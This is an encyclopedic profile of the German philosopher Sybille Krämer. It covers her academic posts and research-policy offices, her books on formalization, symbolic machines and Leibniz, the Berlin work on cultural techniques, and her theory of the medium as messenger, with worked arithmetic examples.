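# Sybille Krämer: the career and work of a philosopher of formalization, media and cultural techniques

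## Who is Sybille Krämer, and what posts and offices has she held?

Sybille Krämer is a German philosopher, born in Trier in 1951. She was professor of theoretical philosophy at Freie Universität Berlin from 1989 to 2018 and has worked at Leuphana University Lüneburg since 2019. She studies how people think with signs, and what calculating on paper, writing, drawing diagrams and using computers enable them to do that they could not do by speech and memory alone. Historians of computing read her work on symbolic machines, her name for systems of written signs and rules that a person can carry out mechanically, and that exist on paper before anyone builds a device. Media theorists know her for a 2008 book that treats the medium as a messenger. More recently she has written about chatbots and the digital humanities, a field that uses computers to analyse texts, images and other sources as data.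 Her books and papers have been translated into nine languages, including English, French, Korean and Czech, according to c:o/re, a research college at RWTH Aachen University where she was a fellow in 2025.

Krämer held one professorship for nearly three decades. She also sat on several of the bodies that advise German governments about universities or distribute research money, but published biographies give conflicting dates for some of these memberships.

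### Training and the first book

Krämer studied philosophy, history and political science at the universities of Hamburg and Marburg. She took her doctorate in 1980 with a dissertation on the socialization of nature and the nature of society. "Socialization" here means, roughly, the way a society draws nature into its own workings, most obviously through technology.

Her first book, *Technik, Gesellschaft und Natur* ("Technology, Society and Nature"), came out two years later, in 1982, with Campus Verlag, as volume 262 of a series of research monographs. The subtitle describes it as an essay on how the three are connected. It has about 190 pages, nineteen of them bibliography. It is very probably the dissertation in print, since the library catalogue files it under "Thesis", its topic matches that of the dissertation, and German universities require doctoral candidates to publish what they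 have submitted, often under a simpler title. Later selections of her publications tend to leave the book out, understandably, since by the end of the 1980s she had moved to the history of formalization, the turning of problems into written signs that people can handle by fixed rules without regard to what the signs mean. Her books of 1988 and 1991 are on that subject.

Krämer also completed her Habilitation in 1988, at the Faculty of Philosophy in Düsseldorf. ZKM's *Sybille Krämer* (2003), a biographical note from the Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, translates the term, which has no exact English equivalent, as "professorial qualification". A scholar who already has a doctorate submits a second large piece of research, normally a book, and gives a lecture before the faculty. If the faculty is satisfied, it grants the right to teach the subject independently. This was the usual route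 to a professorship in the humanities in the 1980s, but it did not guarantee one. Many who passed spent years in temporary posts waiting for a chair, while Krämer received one after a year.

### The Berlin professorship

Freie Universität made her a professor at its Institute of Philosophy in 1989. Her chair was in theoretical philosophy, which in German departments covers knowledge, what exists, logic, language, mind and science. The other main division, practical philosophy, deals with action, and so with ethics, politics and law. English readers may mistake "theoretical" here for the opposite of "applied".

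Freie Universität Berlin (2010) listed Krämer's interests as theories of mind and consciousness and the philosophies of language, images and writing. A librarian's note in *Krämer, Sybille 1951-*, an entry in the theology and religious studies database IxTheo, instead gives her field as the philosophy of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The two descriptions are compatible because the early modern philosophers she works on are rationalists, above all Descartes and Leibniz, and she is largely interested in what they did with written symbols.

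Krämer did much of her work in groups. She was a founding member of the Helmholtz centre for cultural techniques at Humboldt University in 2000, and from 2008 to 2013 she was the spokesperson of a graduate school on notational iconicity, the visual and spatial side of writing. She also joined TOPOI, a "cluster of excellence" on space and knowledge in the ancient world. Such clusters are large, fixed-term research alliances that universities compete for and the federal and state governments fund. Leuphana University Lüneburg gives her membership as 2008 to 2012, and Freie Universität adds that she led a project there, but neither names the project. Krämer is a specialist in Leibniz, but she also studies writing and maps, which gives her good reason to look at societies in which people were still working out how to use them.

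Her professorship ended in April 2018.

### Offices in German and European research

From 2000 to 2006 Krämer was a member of the Wissenschaftsrat, the German Science and Humanities Council. Germany's federal government and sixteen states share responsibility for universities and research, and Friedrich-Schiller-Universität Jena, in *Mummendey weiter im Wissenschaftsrat* (2000), described the council as the authoritative advisory body to both levels of government on the content and structure of higher education and research. The Wissenschaftsrat (2002) announced that the Federal President had appointed new members for three years, on a joint proposal from the main research organisations. If the same rule applied to Krämer, she served two terms.

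During that time the council examined the humanities, her own part of the university. It set up a working group in July 2003 and on 27 January 2006 adopted the Wissenschaftsrat's *Empfehlungen zur Entwicklung und Förderung der Geisteswissenschaften in Deutschland* (2006), a set of recommendations on how to develop and fund these subjects. The council judged German research in the humanities to be very good and recognized abroad, so it thought the habitual talk of a crisis was out of place. But scholars lacked time, and it therefore proposed "research colleges" inside the universities, partly modelled on institutes for advanced study, where they could work for a while without their usual teaching and administration. The council also found that the turn towards "culture" as a common heading for the humanities had widened the range of things scholars studied and brought disciplines closer together,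 but that merging the separate subjects into one science of culture would threaten their standing as sciences.

Krämer had helped to found a centre for cultural techniques only a few years before, but there is no public record of what she thought of that last point. The institutions that mention her membership give only the dates, so we can't attribute any of these recommendations to her. ZKM does mention a working party on research and the future of science policy, which she joined in 2002, but doesn't say whose it was.

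Her next post was at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study of the sort the council had in mind. It invites scholars, usually for one academic year, to work on their own projects. Krämer was a Permanent Fellow, a title for people whose tie to the institute lasts longer than a year, though her fellowship was temporary. Sources disagree on when it began. Leuphana and re:publica's *Sybille Krämer*, a speaker's biography from the Berlin conference on digital society, give 2005 to 2008. But the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Sybille Krämer* gives 2006 to 2008, as did Freie Universität in 2010, two years after the fellowship ended.

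The later dates are more reliable. The Leuphana and re:publica texts both give 2005, but they list the same offices in nearly the same order, so they must go back to one curriculum vitae and don't count as independent sources. The Leuphana text is also old, since it still introduces Krämer as a professor in Berlin and a serving member of a body that she left in 2016. Perhaps the invitation came in 2005 and the fellowship began the year after, but that is a guess.

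Krämer sat on a panel that judged applications to the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's fund for basic research, which began work in 2007. The ERC has a separate panel of researchers for each broad field. HKW's *Sybille Krämer* (2019), a note from the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, an arts centre in Berlin, names hers as "The Human Mind and Its Complexity", which covers psychology, linguistics and philosophy. She did not help to run the ERC, which is governed by a Scientific Council that sets its strategy, but some descriptions of her role could suggest that she did. Short biographies sometimes call her "a member of the European Research Council", and Freie Universität, announcing another of her appointments, called the ERC the highest research institution in the Union and placed her on its "Scientific Panel".

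Krämer served as a panel member for the European Research Council (ERC) from its first year until 2014, according to Leuphana and re:publica. The work is laborious. Panel members read proposals, compare them with the opinions of outside specialists, and rank the applicants, who are funded in that order until the money runs out. They deliberate in confidence, so nobody outside can connect a particular grant with Krämer. During her years on the panel, ERC grants became some of the most coveted in European research.

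Her most influential office was probably her seat in the Senate of the German Research Foundation (Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, DFG). The DFG is Germany's central funder of university research, and researchers elect other researchers to run it. Three of the Senate's 39 members sit there because they preside over other research organisations. According to the DFG, the General Assembly elects the other 36 for three years each, on a rolling system. The Senate shapes the foundation's research policy, sets up its Priority Programmes and Research Units, and issues statements to governments and parliaments. It also decides which review boards to have and how to organise them. These boards assess the applications in each subject, and researchers whose field falls between two of them can have trouble getting funding.

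Krämer served on the Senate from 2010 to 2016. Freie Universität announced her election on 9 July 2010, as one of six new members, and its *Appointed to Senate of German Research Foundation* (2016) listed her among seven members who were leaving by rotation. Leuphana and re:publica both give 2009 as the start, which again seems to be a year early. Starting in 2010 gives exactly two three-year terms, while starting in 2009 would give seven years, which does not fit the rules.

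In the 2016 election, the art historian Peter Geimer won a seat for art history and philosophy, very likely the one Krämer had just given up. There is little to report about her part in the Senate's decisions, as with her other offices. The DFG also funded her graduate school on writing during her first years as a senator, but the school had opened in 2008, two years before her election.

### Visiting posts, an honorary doctorate and Lüneburg

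Krämer has been a visiting professor in Vienna (at the University of Technology and at the Max Reinhardt Seminar, a drama school), Graz, Zurich, Lucerne and Tokyo. A longer list, published by c:o/re in 2025, adds Yale, Stanford, Santa Barbara and Shanghai. These four are missing from the biographies of 2019, so they are probably more recent. According to *Sybille Krämer*, a note from transmediale, the Berlin festival for art and digital culture, her shorter fellowships include those at IFK in Vienna in 2010 and IKKM in Weimar in 2012, both research centres for the study of culture and media, and at MECS in Lüneburg in 2014.

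Linköping University in Sweden gave her an honorary doctorate in 2016. The university's *Honorary Doctors* lists her under arts and sciences, along with earlier recipients such as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the social theorist Jon Elster. The university awards the degree for contributions to society or to a faculty's research and teaching, but the list does not include reasons for individual awards. The doctorate is the only honour that nearly all the later biographies mention.

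Krämer's first contact with Leuphana University was her 2014 fellowship in Lüneburg at MECS, a part of the university that studied computer simulation. In March 2019, not quite a year after leaving her chair, she returned to join Leuphana's Institute for Cultures and Aesthetics of Digital Media. Her title there varies between biographies. UC Santa Barbara calls her a "guest professor", the Goethe-Institut's *Sybille Krämer* calls her a "visiting professor", and HKW, re:publica and c:o/re all use "senior professor".

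Senior and guest professorships differ less than their names suggest. Professors at German state universities are mostly civil servants and have to retire at a fixed age. A senior professorship (Seniorprofessur) lets a university keep a retired scholar, or take one on from elsewhere, to teach and do research under a limited agreement. The holder does not occupy a regular chair and usually has no share in running the department. A guest professorship is also temporary, but younger scholars with a post at another university can hold one too. Krämer, who retired in Berlin and teaches in Lüneburg, could fairly be called either. "Senior professor" is the better choice because the 2019 announcements and the most recent account of her career use it, and re:publica listed her as Seniorprofessorin.

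Krämer has continued to work since retiring. She is a cooperation partner of the research project "How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?", and in 2025 Suhrkamp published her book *Der Stachel des Digitalen* ("The Sting of the Digital"), on the humanities and the digital humanities. In July of that year she spent a week as a fellow at c:o/re in Aachen. Her question there was how chatbots can answer so many questions suitably when, in her view, they neither understand human language nor have any access to the world.

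## What did her early books say about formalization and the computer?

In 1988, the year of her Habilitation, Krämer published *Symbolische Maschinen* ("Symbolic Machines"), an outline history of formalization. She argues that people taught themselves to compute like machines long before anyone built a computer, and she calls this skill the "computer in us". On her account, twentieth-century engineers built hardware for a way of working that clerks and schoolchildren had already mastered.

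Krämer argues that people had to acquire the skill of building and using formal systems, and that this skill has a history. The systems themselves have no past. The rules of addition, for example, are the same whoever applies them and contain no trace of how people came by them. The Berlin media theorist Wolfgang Ernst quotes Krämer's argument, along with other passages from her opening pages, in his lectures, *Vorlesungen zu Schrift und Zahl*.

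### Calculating without knowing what zero is

Krämer sets three conditions for formalization. The signs must be written, so that a person can go back to them, cross them out or replace them. The rules must be schematic, which means that anyone can follow them step by step without judgement or inspiration. And people must be able to apply the rules without considering what the signs mean. A procedure that meets these conditions can run on a symbolic machine, which only turns rows of symbols into other rows of symbols.

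Ordinary multiplication is a good example. Here is 45 × 24 in columns:

```
      4 5
  ×   2 4
  -------
    1 8 0
    9 0
  -------
  1 0 8 0
```

The pupil starts with the 4 at the bottom right and the 5 above it. The multiplication table, learned by heart, gives 20 for this pair. The rule is to write the right-hand digit, 0, and carry the left-hand digit, 2, to the next column. The same 4 and the 4 at the top left give 16, and adding the 2 makes 18. No digits remain, so the pupil writes down both digits of 18, which completes the row 180.

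The pupil then does the same with the 2 at the bottom left, but starts the new row one column further to the left. 2 times 5 is 10, so the pupil writes 0 and keeps 1. 2 times 4 is 8, and the 1 makes 9. Now the pupil adds the two rows, column by column from the right. The rightmost column holds only a 0, which the pupil copies. The next holds 8 and 0, for which the addition table gives 8. The next holds 1 and 9, which add up to 10, so the pupil writes 0 and keeps 1. Nothing is left to add to that 1, so the pupil writes it down, and the answer is 1080.

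Zeros appear at every stage, but the pupil never has to say whether a zero is a number, a sign for the absence of one, or just a mark that keeps a column open. For the calculation, it is a round shape with its own entries in the tables. The pupil also doesn't need to know that the 2 in 24 stands for twenty, because starting one column further left accounts for that.

*Culture, Technology, Cultural Techniques* (Krämer and Bredekamp 2013), which Krämer wrote with the art historian Horst Bredekamp and first published in German in 2003, describes this kind of calculation as a "mechanism of forgetting". People calculate more reliably the more they behave like machines, and they can do it without any theory of numbers, so knowing how becomes separate from knowing that. The essay presents this as a gain because it made arithmetic accessible to people who had no time for the theory.

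Leibniz's binary notation, which writes every number with the digits 0 and 1, leaves even less to learn. Seven is 111 and three is 11:

```
    1 1 1
  +   1 1
  -------
  1 0 1 0
```

In binary addition, two 1s in a column give 0 with 1 to carry, and three 1s give 1 with 1 to carry. When 111 and 11 are added, the right-hand column has two 1s, which give 0 with 1 to carry. The middle column now has three 1s, which give 1 with 1 to carry. The left-hand column has a 1 and the carried 1, which give 0 with 1 to carry into a new column. The result is 1010, which is ten. Someone who followed these rules would get it right even if they took the digits for a pattern of black and white beads. Krämer (1996) points out in *Mind, Symbolism, Formalism* that Leibniz also tried to design a machine that would work on binary digits. He had begun to see that a device can in principle carry out whatever people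 can formalize.

For Krämer, a calculus is a set of signs with rules for forming and transforming strings of them. It yields knowledge only if someone has also found an interpretation that links it to some range of objects, and under which the formulas the rules permit correspond to true sentences about those objects. The merchant can forget what the numerals mean while multiplying, but has to remember afterwards that 1080 is a sum of money.

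### From the counting board to the calculus

Before written arithmetic, Europeans mostly calculated by moving counters on a board and used numerals to record the result. Indo-Arabic numerals did both jobs, since their ten signs represent infinitely many numbers and people calculate by manipulating the signs themselves. Krämer and Bredekamp hold that the written method had become canonical by the fifteenth century and then spread to merchants and general schooling. They credit this spread to Adam Ries, the author of popular German textbooks. Their date is early for Germany, since Ries was still teaching the counting board alongside written arithmetic in 1522.

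François Viète extended the method from numerals to letters at the end of the sixteenth century. Earlier algebraists could solve a problem such as "a square and ten times its root make 39" and explain in words how to treat others like it. Viète used letters for the known quantities as well as the unknown one. In modern notation, the problem becomes x² + bx = c, and its positive solution is x = √(c + b²/4) − b/2. With b = 10 and c = 39, this gives √64 − 5 = 3. The formula covers every problem of that form, and one can transform it by rules without deciding which numbers the letters stand for.

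Descartes carried the procedure into geometry. To find where a circle of radius 5 meets a certain straight line, one can draw both and look, or do without the drawing and write x² + y² = 25 for the circle and y = x + 1 for the line. Substituting the second equation into the first and simplifying gives x² + x − 12 = 0, so x is 3 or −4, and the line cuts the circle at (3, 4) and (−4, −3). Krämer and Bredekamp say that Descartes recoded figures into sequences of numbers. That description fits today's textbooks better than Descartes' own *Géométrie*, where the letters stand for lengths of lines.

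Leibniz's infinitesimal calculus is the hardest and most interesting case for Krämer's thesis. If x grows by a tiny amount dx, the curve y = x² rises by (x + dx)² − x², which is 2x·dx + dx². Dropping dx² and dividing by dx gives the slope, 2x. The division is allowed only if dx is not zero, but then dx² cannot simply be dropped. Leibniz's supporters and opponents argued about whether such magnitudes exist. In Krämer's reading, Leibniz stays out of this dispute, since the calculus is coherent and people can calculate correctly with it whichever side is right.

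This is a convincing account of how mathematicians worked. They got correct results for well over a century before anyone gave the calculus a rigorous foundation. But mathematicians still had to answer the question about infinitesimals that Leibniz could postpone, because the rules alone can't explain why dropping dx² leads to true answers. By Krämer's own standard, a calculus needs an interpretation before it gives knowledge.

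Krämer and Bredekamp also make the stronger claim that almost all the major mathematical breakthroughs of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries show the power of decimal calculation. This probably oversimplifies the history, because Viète was also reworking Greek methods of analysis, which Krämer discusses at length in her next book. Written arithmetic was not mathematicians' only model of what signs could do.

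### What calculation did to reason

Her next book, *Berechenbare Vernunft* ("Calculable Reason"), came out of her Habilitation. The earlier *Symbolische Maschinen* could easily be mistaken for the thesis because it appeared in the year of the degree. According to the imprint of Krämer (1991), *Berechenbare Vernunft* is a shortened version of a 1988 Düsseldorf thesis, "Operativer Symbolismus" ("Operative Symbolism"). The library catalogue RelBib lists the book as the complete thesis, but the imprint is the better authority.

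The thesis title names the book's main idea. Under what Krämer calls ontological symbolism, a sign stands for an object that exists independently of it, and reasoning with the sign is really reasoning about the object. Under operative symbolism, people make and transform signs by rules that don't depend on what the signs stand for. They may interpret the signs later, perhaps in several ways. Krämer admits that both categories are idealized. She thinks the ontological kind dominated Greek antiquity, even in mathematics, and that the operative kind gained ground from the fifteenth century to the seventeenth.

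The book starts with the Pythagoreans, who did arithmetic by laying out pebbles. Four pebbles in a square embodied the number four more than they represented it. Then Greek mathematicians discovered that the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure, so proofs had to deal with a ratio that no arrangement of pebbles can show. Krämer sees this as the beginning of a gap between symbol and thing, which Plato justified by treating drawn figures as stand-ins for ideal objects. Greek mathematics nevertheless remained tied to objects.

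In the *Regulae*, an early and unfinished set of rules for directing the mind, Descartes still required anyone reasoning with symbols to keep the symbolized objects constantly in view. Leibniz dropped this requirement. He argued that a finite mind can't take in the infinitely many attributes of things, so all human reasoning has to work through signs. Everyday language works well for conversation but is too vague and metaphorical for such reasoning. People therefore need an artificial notation, meant to be read rather than heard, and mathematics already had some. Leibniz called reasoning with such a notation "blind", but he didn't mean this as a criticism.

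This changed the idea of reason. If a person can reason correctly without being aware of what the reasoning is about, then reasoning can be separated from consciousness. Truth within a formal system reduces to correctness, so a sentence is true if the rules produce it, and an error of thought is a mistake in calculation. Leibniz hoped for a universal calculus that would derive every true sentence and settle every dispute. Krämer notes that the logicians Gödel, Church and Kleene proved in the twentieth century that no such calculus is possible, though "local" ones for limited fields are. In her book she also finds a limit in Leibniz's own philosophy, since formal knowledge leaves out what is individual about a thing.

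In her 1996 article, Krämer denies that Leibniz thought of the mind as a computer. Leibniz asks readers to imagine a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, so that they could walk inside. They would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz saw the calculus as a norm, a method people should follow if they want reliable knowledge, rather than a description of how they actually think. They need the method because their minds don't naturally work that way.

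### Turing's machine and Husserl's complaint

Krämer thinks this changed with Alan Turing, the English mathematician who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes signs on a tape divided into squares. A finite table of rules determines what it does. The machine needs only two rules to add one to a binary number, starting at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square to the left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 into 1100, or eleven into twelve.

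Several logicians had proposed equivalent definitions of what is computable, so mathematically Turing's was only one of a series. Krämer and Bredekamp give three reasons why it mattered more than the others. First, Turing claimed that his machine makes explicit what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. Second, his definition makes text and machine interchangeable. The two-line table above is a piece of writing, but a device built to follow it is a machine, and a person who follows it by hand acts as one while doing so. Third, since a table is a string of signs, one can write it on the tape of a universal machine, which then imitates the machine the table describes, and programming a computer amounts to doing this.

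Krämer is more cautious in the 1996 article. She calls Turing the first author, as far as she can see, to treat mechanical procedures as suitable descriptions of human cognition, citing his report "Intelligent Machinery", which he wrote after the 1936 paper. She also warns against mistaking a human-made medium for the mind's natural equipment. So she can accept the 1936 machine as an analysis of work done on paper and still reject it as a theory of thinking. But her essay with Bredekamp describes a family resemblance between mind and machine, which is hard to reconcile with this warning.

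The philosopher Edmund Husserl published the first parts of *The Crisis of European Sciences* in the same year as Turing's paper. Husserl complained that science had turned into a technique of formulas and lost touch with the experience that gave it meaning. Scientists who handle symbols by rule get results, but they may no longer understand what the results are about. Krämer and Bredekamp see in this complaint an old European fear that meaning is lost once letters turn into formulas.

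Krämer argues in her early books that formulas make mathematical objects accessible to the senses. People can see the signs for infinitesimal magnitudes and imaginary numbers and move them about on paper, even though they can't see the objects themselves. Some of these objects came into being only through such work. She also argues that written arithmetic gave a great many people their first real access to mathematics, rather than alienating them from it.

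This is a good answer to the charge that formalization is remote from the senses, but a weaker one to the charge that people stop understanding what they do, because the essay itself says that skill becomes separate from knowledge. Krämer's best defence is her condition that people set meaning aside during the calculation and return to it afterwards. Husserl worried that the sciences might neglect to return to it, and the history of notation can't rule that out.

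### A later revision: formulas need space

In the early books, formalization is mainly about following rules and disregarding meaning. In *Mathematizing power, formalization, and the diagrammatical mind*, Krämer (2014) instead emphasizes its visual side. She rejects the assumption that formal work is inherently remote from the senses, and argues that formalizing something means laying it out in a line, where people can see it. Formulas and diagrams both use spatial relations to represent and operate on things that are neither spatial nor visible. She presents Descartes as a pioneer in using the two-dimensional surface as an instrument of thought, whereas the older account stressed how he turned figures into algebra.

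The multiplication above supports her. If the pupil writes the second row one column too far to the right, the answer comes out as 270, even though every digit in that row is correct. The place of a digit carries as much information as its shape. Krämer was already aware of this, since her 1991 book treats written signs as objects that people handle. She now makes space the common basis of calculating and drawing, which links her early work to her later study of diagrams.

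Not all of this seems essential to computation. Turing remarked in 1936 that people sometimes use the two dimensions of the page in elementary arithmetic but can always avoid doing so, and he therefore gave his machine a one-dimensional tape. A blind mathematician can calculate in Braille. Some fixed order of signs seems indispensable, while sight and the flat page are very powerful aids for human beings. Krämer has nevertheless continued in this direction. In her 2025 book *Der Stachel des Digitalen*, she discusses Turing's machine tables under the heading of the diagrammatic.

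### How others used and criticized the books

The most concrete use of her account comes from engineering. Karl-Eugen Kurrer, a historian of structural analysis, took up her idea of operative symbol use in *The History of the Theory of Structures* (2018). Structural engineers of the early twentieth century turned their theory into formal schemes that an assistant could work through on paper. Konrad Zuse, later a pioneer of the computer, had to do such work as a student. In 1934 he completed a project on a structure with nine degrees of static indeterminacy, which means that the conditions of equilibrium leave nine forces unknown and nine further equations must be solved together. On this view, the paper schemes were forerunners of computer calculation. The case fits Krämer's thesis very well, because the symbolic machine came a few years before the physical one.

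Ernst draws on *Symbolische Maschinen* but objects to its central term. He argues in the *Vorlesungen* that a symbolic machine lacks reality as long as it remains symbolic. Giving it physical form makes a decisive difference, because real devices take time and obey thermodynamics, and none has the endless tape that Turing's theory requires. Ernst's media history therefore begins where people build sign systems into apparatus that runs on its own. He is right that a program on paper does nothing by itself. But a pupil doing sums with a pencil is also a physical system with limits, and Krämer's history is about how people came to carry out such procedures.

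There is little sign of debate between Krämer and historians of mathematics or logic, although parts of her account are open to challenge. For example, she counts Gottlob Frege among the followers of Leibniz's programme. Frege built a formal language with strict rules of inference, but he also attacked mathematicians who treated arithmetic as a game with empty signs. Krämer could answer that Frege's rules apply to the shapes of formulas, whatever he believed about their content.

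## How did she come to study media and cultural techniques, and with whom?

From 1999 Krämer worked in several large research groups in Berlin, and her interests widened from calculation to speech, writing, images and maps. She joined a research centre on cultures of the performative, which ran at Freie Universität until 2010. At Humboldt University she helped to found the Helmholtz centre for cultural techniques. These are the routine practices of working with things and symbols, such as writing, counting or drawing maps, that a culture's knowledge depends on. She led projects in the centre's group "Bild, Schrift, Zahl" ("Image, Script, Number") between 2001 and 2007, and then chaired the graduate school on notational iconicity.

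An utterance is performative if a speaker does something by making it, as a registrar does by declaring two people married. The research centre, led by the theatre scholar Erika Fischer-Lichte, extended this idea to ritual, games, laughter and military music. Its members wanted to widen the model of "culture as text", which had prevailed into the 1980s, to "culture as performance", according to the DFG's project record, *SFB 447*. Krämer's own project there was about why words hurt. Insults are a good test for a theory of language because their dictionary meaning explains little of the injury. The linguist Ekkehard König ran another project that dealt partly with verbal aggression.

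In *Sprache, Sprechakt, Kommunikation* ("Language, Speech Act, Communication"), her 2001 book on twentieth-century theories of language, Krämer opposed a view held by many linguists. They think speakers know a system of rules, which they apply more or less faultily when they talk, and that the language is the same whether it is spoken or written. As her translator Anthony Enns explains in *Medium, Messenger, Transmission*, Krämer holds that language exists only in voice, writing, gesture or some other material form, and that this is a basic fact about it. In 2002 she and König edited a volume on the dispute, *Gibt es eine Sprache hinter dem Sprechen?* ("Is There a Language behind Speaking?"). Her opponents can point out that people say a sentence aloud and then write the same sentence down, so something evidently stays the same. But Krämer needs only the weaker claim that a sentence always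 has some medium, and she was already doing media theory when she made it.

The Helmholtz centre had eight founding members, and Krämer was the only one from Freie Universität. The others included the media theorist Friedrich Kittler, the cultural historian Thomas Macho and the mathematician Jochen Brüning. The Zentrum für Kulturtechnik's *History* dates the foundation to 1999, while ZKM gives 2000. The founding may have taken some time, since the university's page also lists "Bild, Schrift, Zahl" among the original departments, and that group's funding began only in 2001.

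### Against culture as text

Another founder was Horst Bredekamp, professor of art history at Humboldt University since 1993. He has written on Renaissance art, political imagery and the relation between art and technology. In 2000 he set up the centre's project on "the technical picture", which, according to the profile *Horst Bredekamp*, develops methods for studying images in science, technology and medicine. He and Krämer edited the volume *Bild, Schrift, Zahl*, which opens with their 2003 essay on culture and technology.

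Krämer and Bredekamp start with the word "culture". In Latin it referred to the manual work of tilling fields and tending gardens. Later it came to mean the cultivation of the mind, and in the twentieth century many scholars treated a culture as a collection of signs to be read like a text. They think this habit hides three things. Scholars count pictures in museums as culture but dismiss the ones scientists work with as illustrations. Educated people admit without embarrassment that they can't follow a formula. And historians who study the passage from speech to writing treat writing as recorded speech, which leaves out musical notation, algebra, logic and computer programs.

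By the authors' own account this opponent was already in retreat. Theorists of performance had turned to actions, and historians of science had gone into laboratories to see what researchers do with instruments and drawings. Krämer and Bredekamp proposed to bring these efforts together under the heading of cultural techniques. They thought the networked computer made this timely, because it is at once a machine, a medium and a thing people use every day. They describe their approach in seven points, which in plain words are these:

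1. A cultural technique is a procedure for working with things and symbols.
2. People can master it without being able to explain it.
3. It trains the body into habits that people exercise in everyday life.
4. It can also give scientists the material means to make discoveries and to form new theoretical objects, such as the number zero.
5. When cultural techniques change, new media develop out of the interplay of print, image, sound and number.
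6. These media give people new ways of perceiving, communicating and knowing.
7. Scholars notice such changes where they cross the boundaries between disciplines, because the changes don't fit inside any one subject.

The list is rather odd as a definition. The first three points set out what makes something a cultural technique, and written arithmetic, the essay's main example, easily meets them. The last point is about the people who study cultural techniques, and the two before it make a claim about history.

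Krämer and Bredekamp do not say in the essay who wrote what, but its references give a fair idea. They cite Krämer's earlier publications on formalization and Turing. On images, they cite Bredekamp's study of Galileo as a draughtsman, his book on early modern cabinets of curiosities, and the plan he shared with the art historian Gottfried Boehm for a discipline devoted to images. Each seems to have contributed a field that the textual model had neglected, and they agreed that pictures and formulas both let people see and handle things that are otherwise invisible.

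### How much counts as a cultural technique?

Knitting also fits the first three points. Knitters follow a procedure, the skill becomes a habit, and few of them could explain exactly what their fingers do. If knitting is a cultural technique, almost any skill seems to count as one.

In its account of this founding project, the Hermann von Helmholtz Centre for Cultural Techniques says that the Berlin group restricted the term "cultural techniques" to image, script and number, and dealt mainly with mathematically oriented uses of symbols and the turning points in their history. Its subjects still ranged from Mesopotamian calendars to hypertext. Macho and the cultural historian Christian Kassung later offered a criterion for such a restriction, which Schüttpelz (2026) quotes in *The Media-Anthropological Turn of Cultural Techniques*: cultural techniques do symbolic work and can refer to themselves.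 For example, one can write about writing or paint a painter at an easel, but ploughing cannot refer to itself in this way.

Bernhard Siegert, a media theorist in Weimar, uses the concept of cultural techniques much more broadly. He thinks every culture begins by drawing distinctions, such as inside and outside or sacred and profane, and that people need media to work with these distinctions. A door, for example, marks the distinction between inside and outside but belongs to neither. On this account, architecture and political space belong to the subject as much as arithmetic does.

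Erhard Schüttpelz finds Siegert's formulation compelling but argues that the term "cultural techniques" is, strictly speaking, redundant, because people acquire all their techniques by learning and teaching, which makes all techniques cultural. He also rejects Kassung and Macho's criterion, because farming, hunting, cooking and sport are full of symbolic work and self-reference. His examples include the granaries of the Dogon people and the Olympic Games. He would rather begin with the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who counted trained uses of the body as techniques. He complains that German scholars have been timid about learning from anthropology and world history.

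Schüttpelz is probably right that no definition will separate the two groups cleanly, but Krämer and Bredekamp never promised one, and they say that a term connecting several disciplines may stay a little vague. The narrow version also has a practical advantage. A historian can write out all the signs and rules of long multiplication and then see exactly which knowledge the pupil can do without, which nobody can do for a dance or a harvest. The drawback is that people who start from formal notation may come to treat it as the model for everything else, and the essay begins in a field and a garden but does not return to either for an example.

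Kittler was closer to Krämer's interest in mathematics, but he put far more weight on machines. In her 2006 article "The Cultural Techniques of Time Axis Manipulation", she reads his history of media as a history of ways to control time. A sound is over as soon as someone has made it, but a gramophone record turns a sequence of sounds into a groove, which the listener can stop, repeat or play backwards. Writing had long done something similar for speech, but only for the part that letters can capture, whereas a record also keeps the cough and the hiss. Krämer's sympathetic reading makes Kittler a theorist of cultural techniques. She did not accept his famous statement that media determine our situation, and her next book was partly an argument against it.

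### The medium as a messenger

*Medium, Bote, Übertragung* came out in 2008, and in English in 2015 as *Medium, Messenger, Transmission*. It very likely grew out of a research grant for the question "What is a medium?". The DFG's *Professorin Dr. Sybille Krämer* lists the grant with the same subtitle as the German book, "a small metaphysics of mediality".

Krämer contrasts two ideas of communication. In the theory of the engineers Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, a sender transmits a signal to a distant receiver and tries to protect it from noise. In the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory, people talk in order to understand one another, and when they succeed it is as if they spoke with one voice. With deliberate irony, Krämer calls these the "postal" and the "erotic" principle, and she favors the postal one. She argues that most of the communication that holds communities together is one-way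 rather than dialogue, and that it connects people without removing the distance between them.

Her model for this is the messenger, who stands between two parties who can't reach each other and speaks for someone else. He need not believe the message and is not responsible for its content. He makes it perceptible to the receiver, and does this best when he draws no attention to himself. Other media work in a similar way. People at the cinema, for example, see a story and notice the strip of film only when it jams. Krämer concludes that media are not independent powers in history, and that they always carry something from outside themselves that they did not produce.

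In the book, Krämer tests this on some unusual cases. Burkhardt (2009), in *Was haben Engel, Viren und Medien miteinander gemein?*, remarked that the book centres on angels and viruses rather than television or the computer. Money perhaps suits the model best. It transfers ownership between people whose goods have nothing in common, because a price makes grain comparable with shoes. Buyers and sellers don't care which coin changes hands or where it has been. Krämer adds that every messenger can turn into something else, and money does so when people begin to want it for its own sake.

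A virus fits the model in one respect, because infection is physical and goes in only one direction. Otherwise it is a strange messenger. Nobody sent it, and it delivers instructions for copying itself. It also greatly changes the host cell, which a discreet messenger should not do. The comparison is probably more useful for understanding contagion than for understanding newspapers.

The witness is a harder and more important case. Witnesses have perceived something their listeners could not, and they are supposed to report it without adding opinions. Krämer compares them to instruments for collecting and retrieving data. Yet a court also has to decide whether to trust the witness as a person. A messenger can do his job well while delivering a message he thinks is false, but a witness who does the same commits perjury. Krämer takes account of credibility, and describes the martyr, who guarantees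 the truth with his own suffering, as the extreme form of witnessing. But this means that testimony can't be separated from the person who gives it. She continued with the subject in *Testimony/Bearing Witness* (2017), which she edited with the literary scholar Sigrid Weigel. The volume combines the philosophers' question of when to believe others with the moral and historical questions that survivors' testimony raises.

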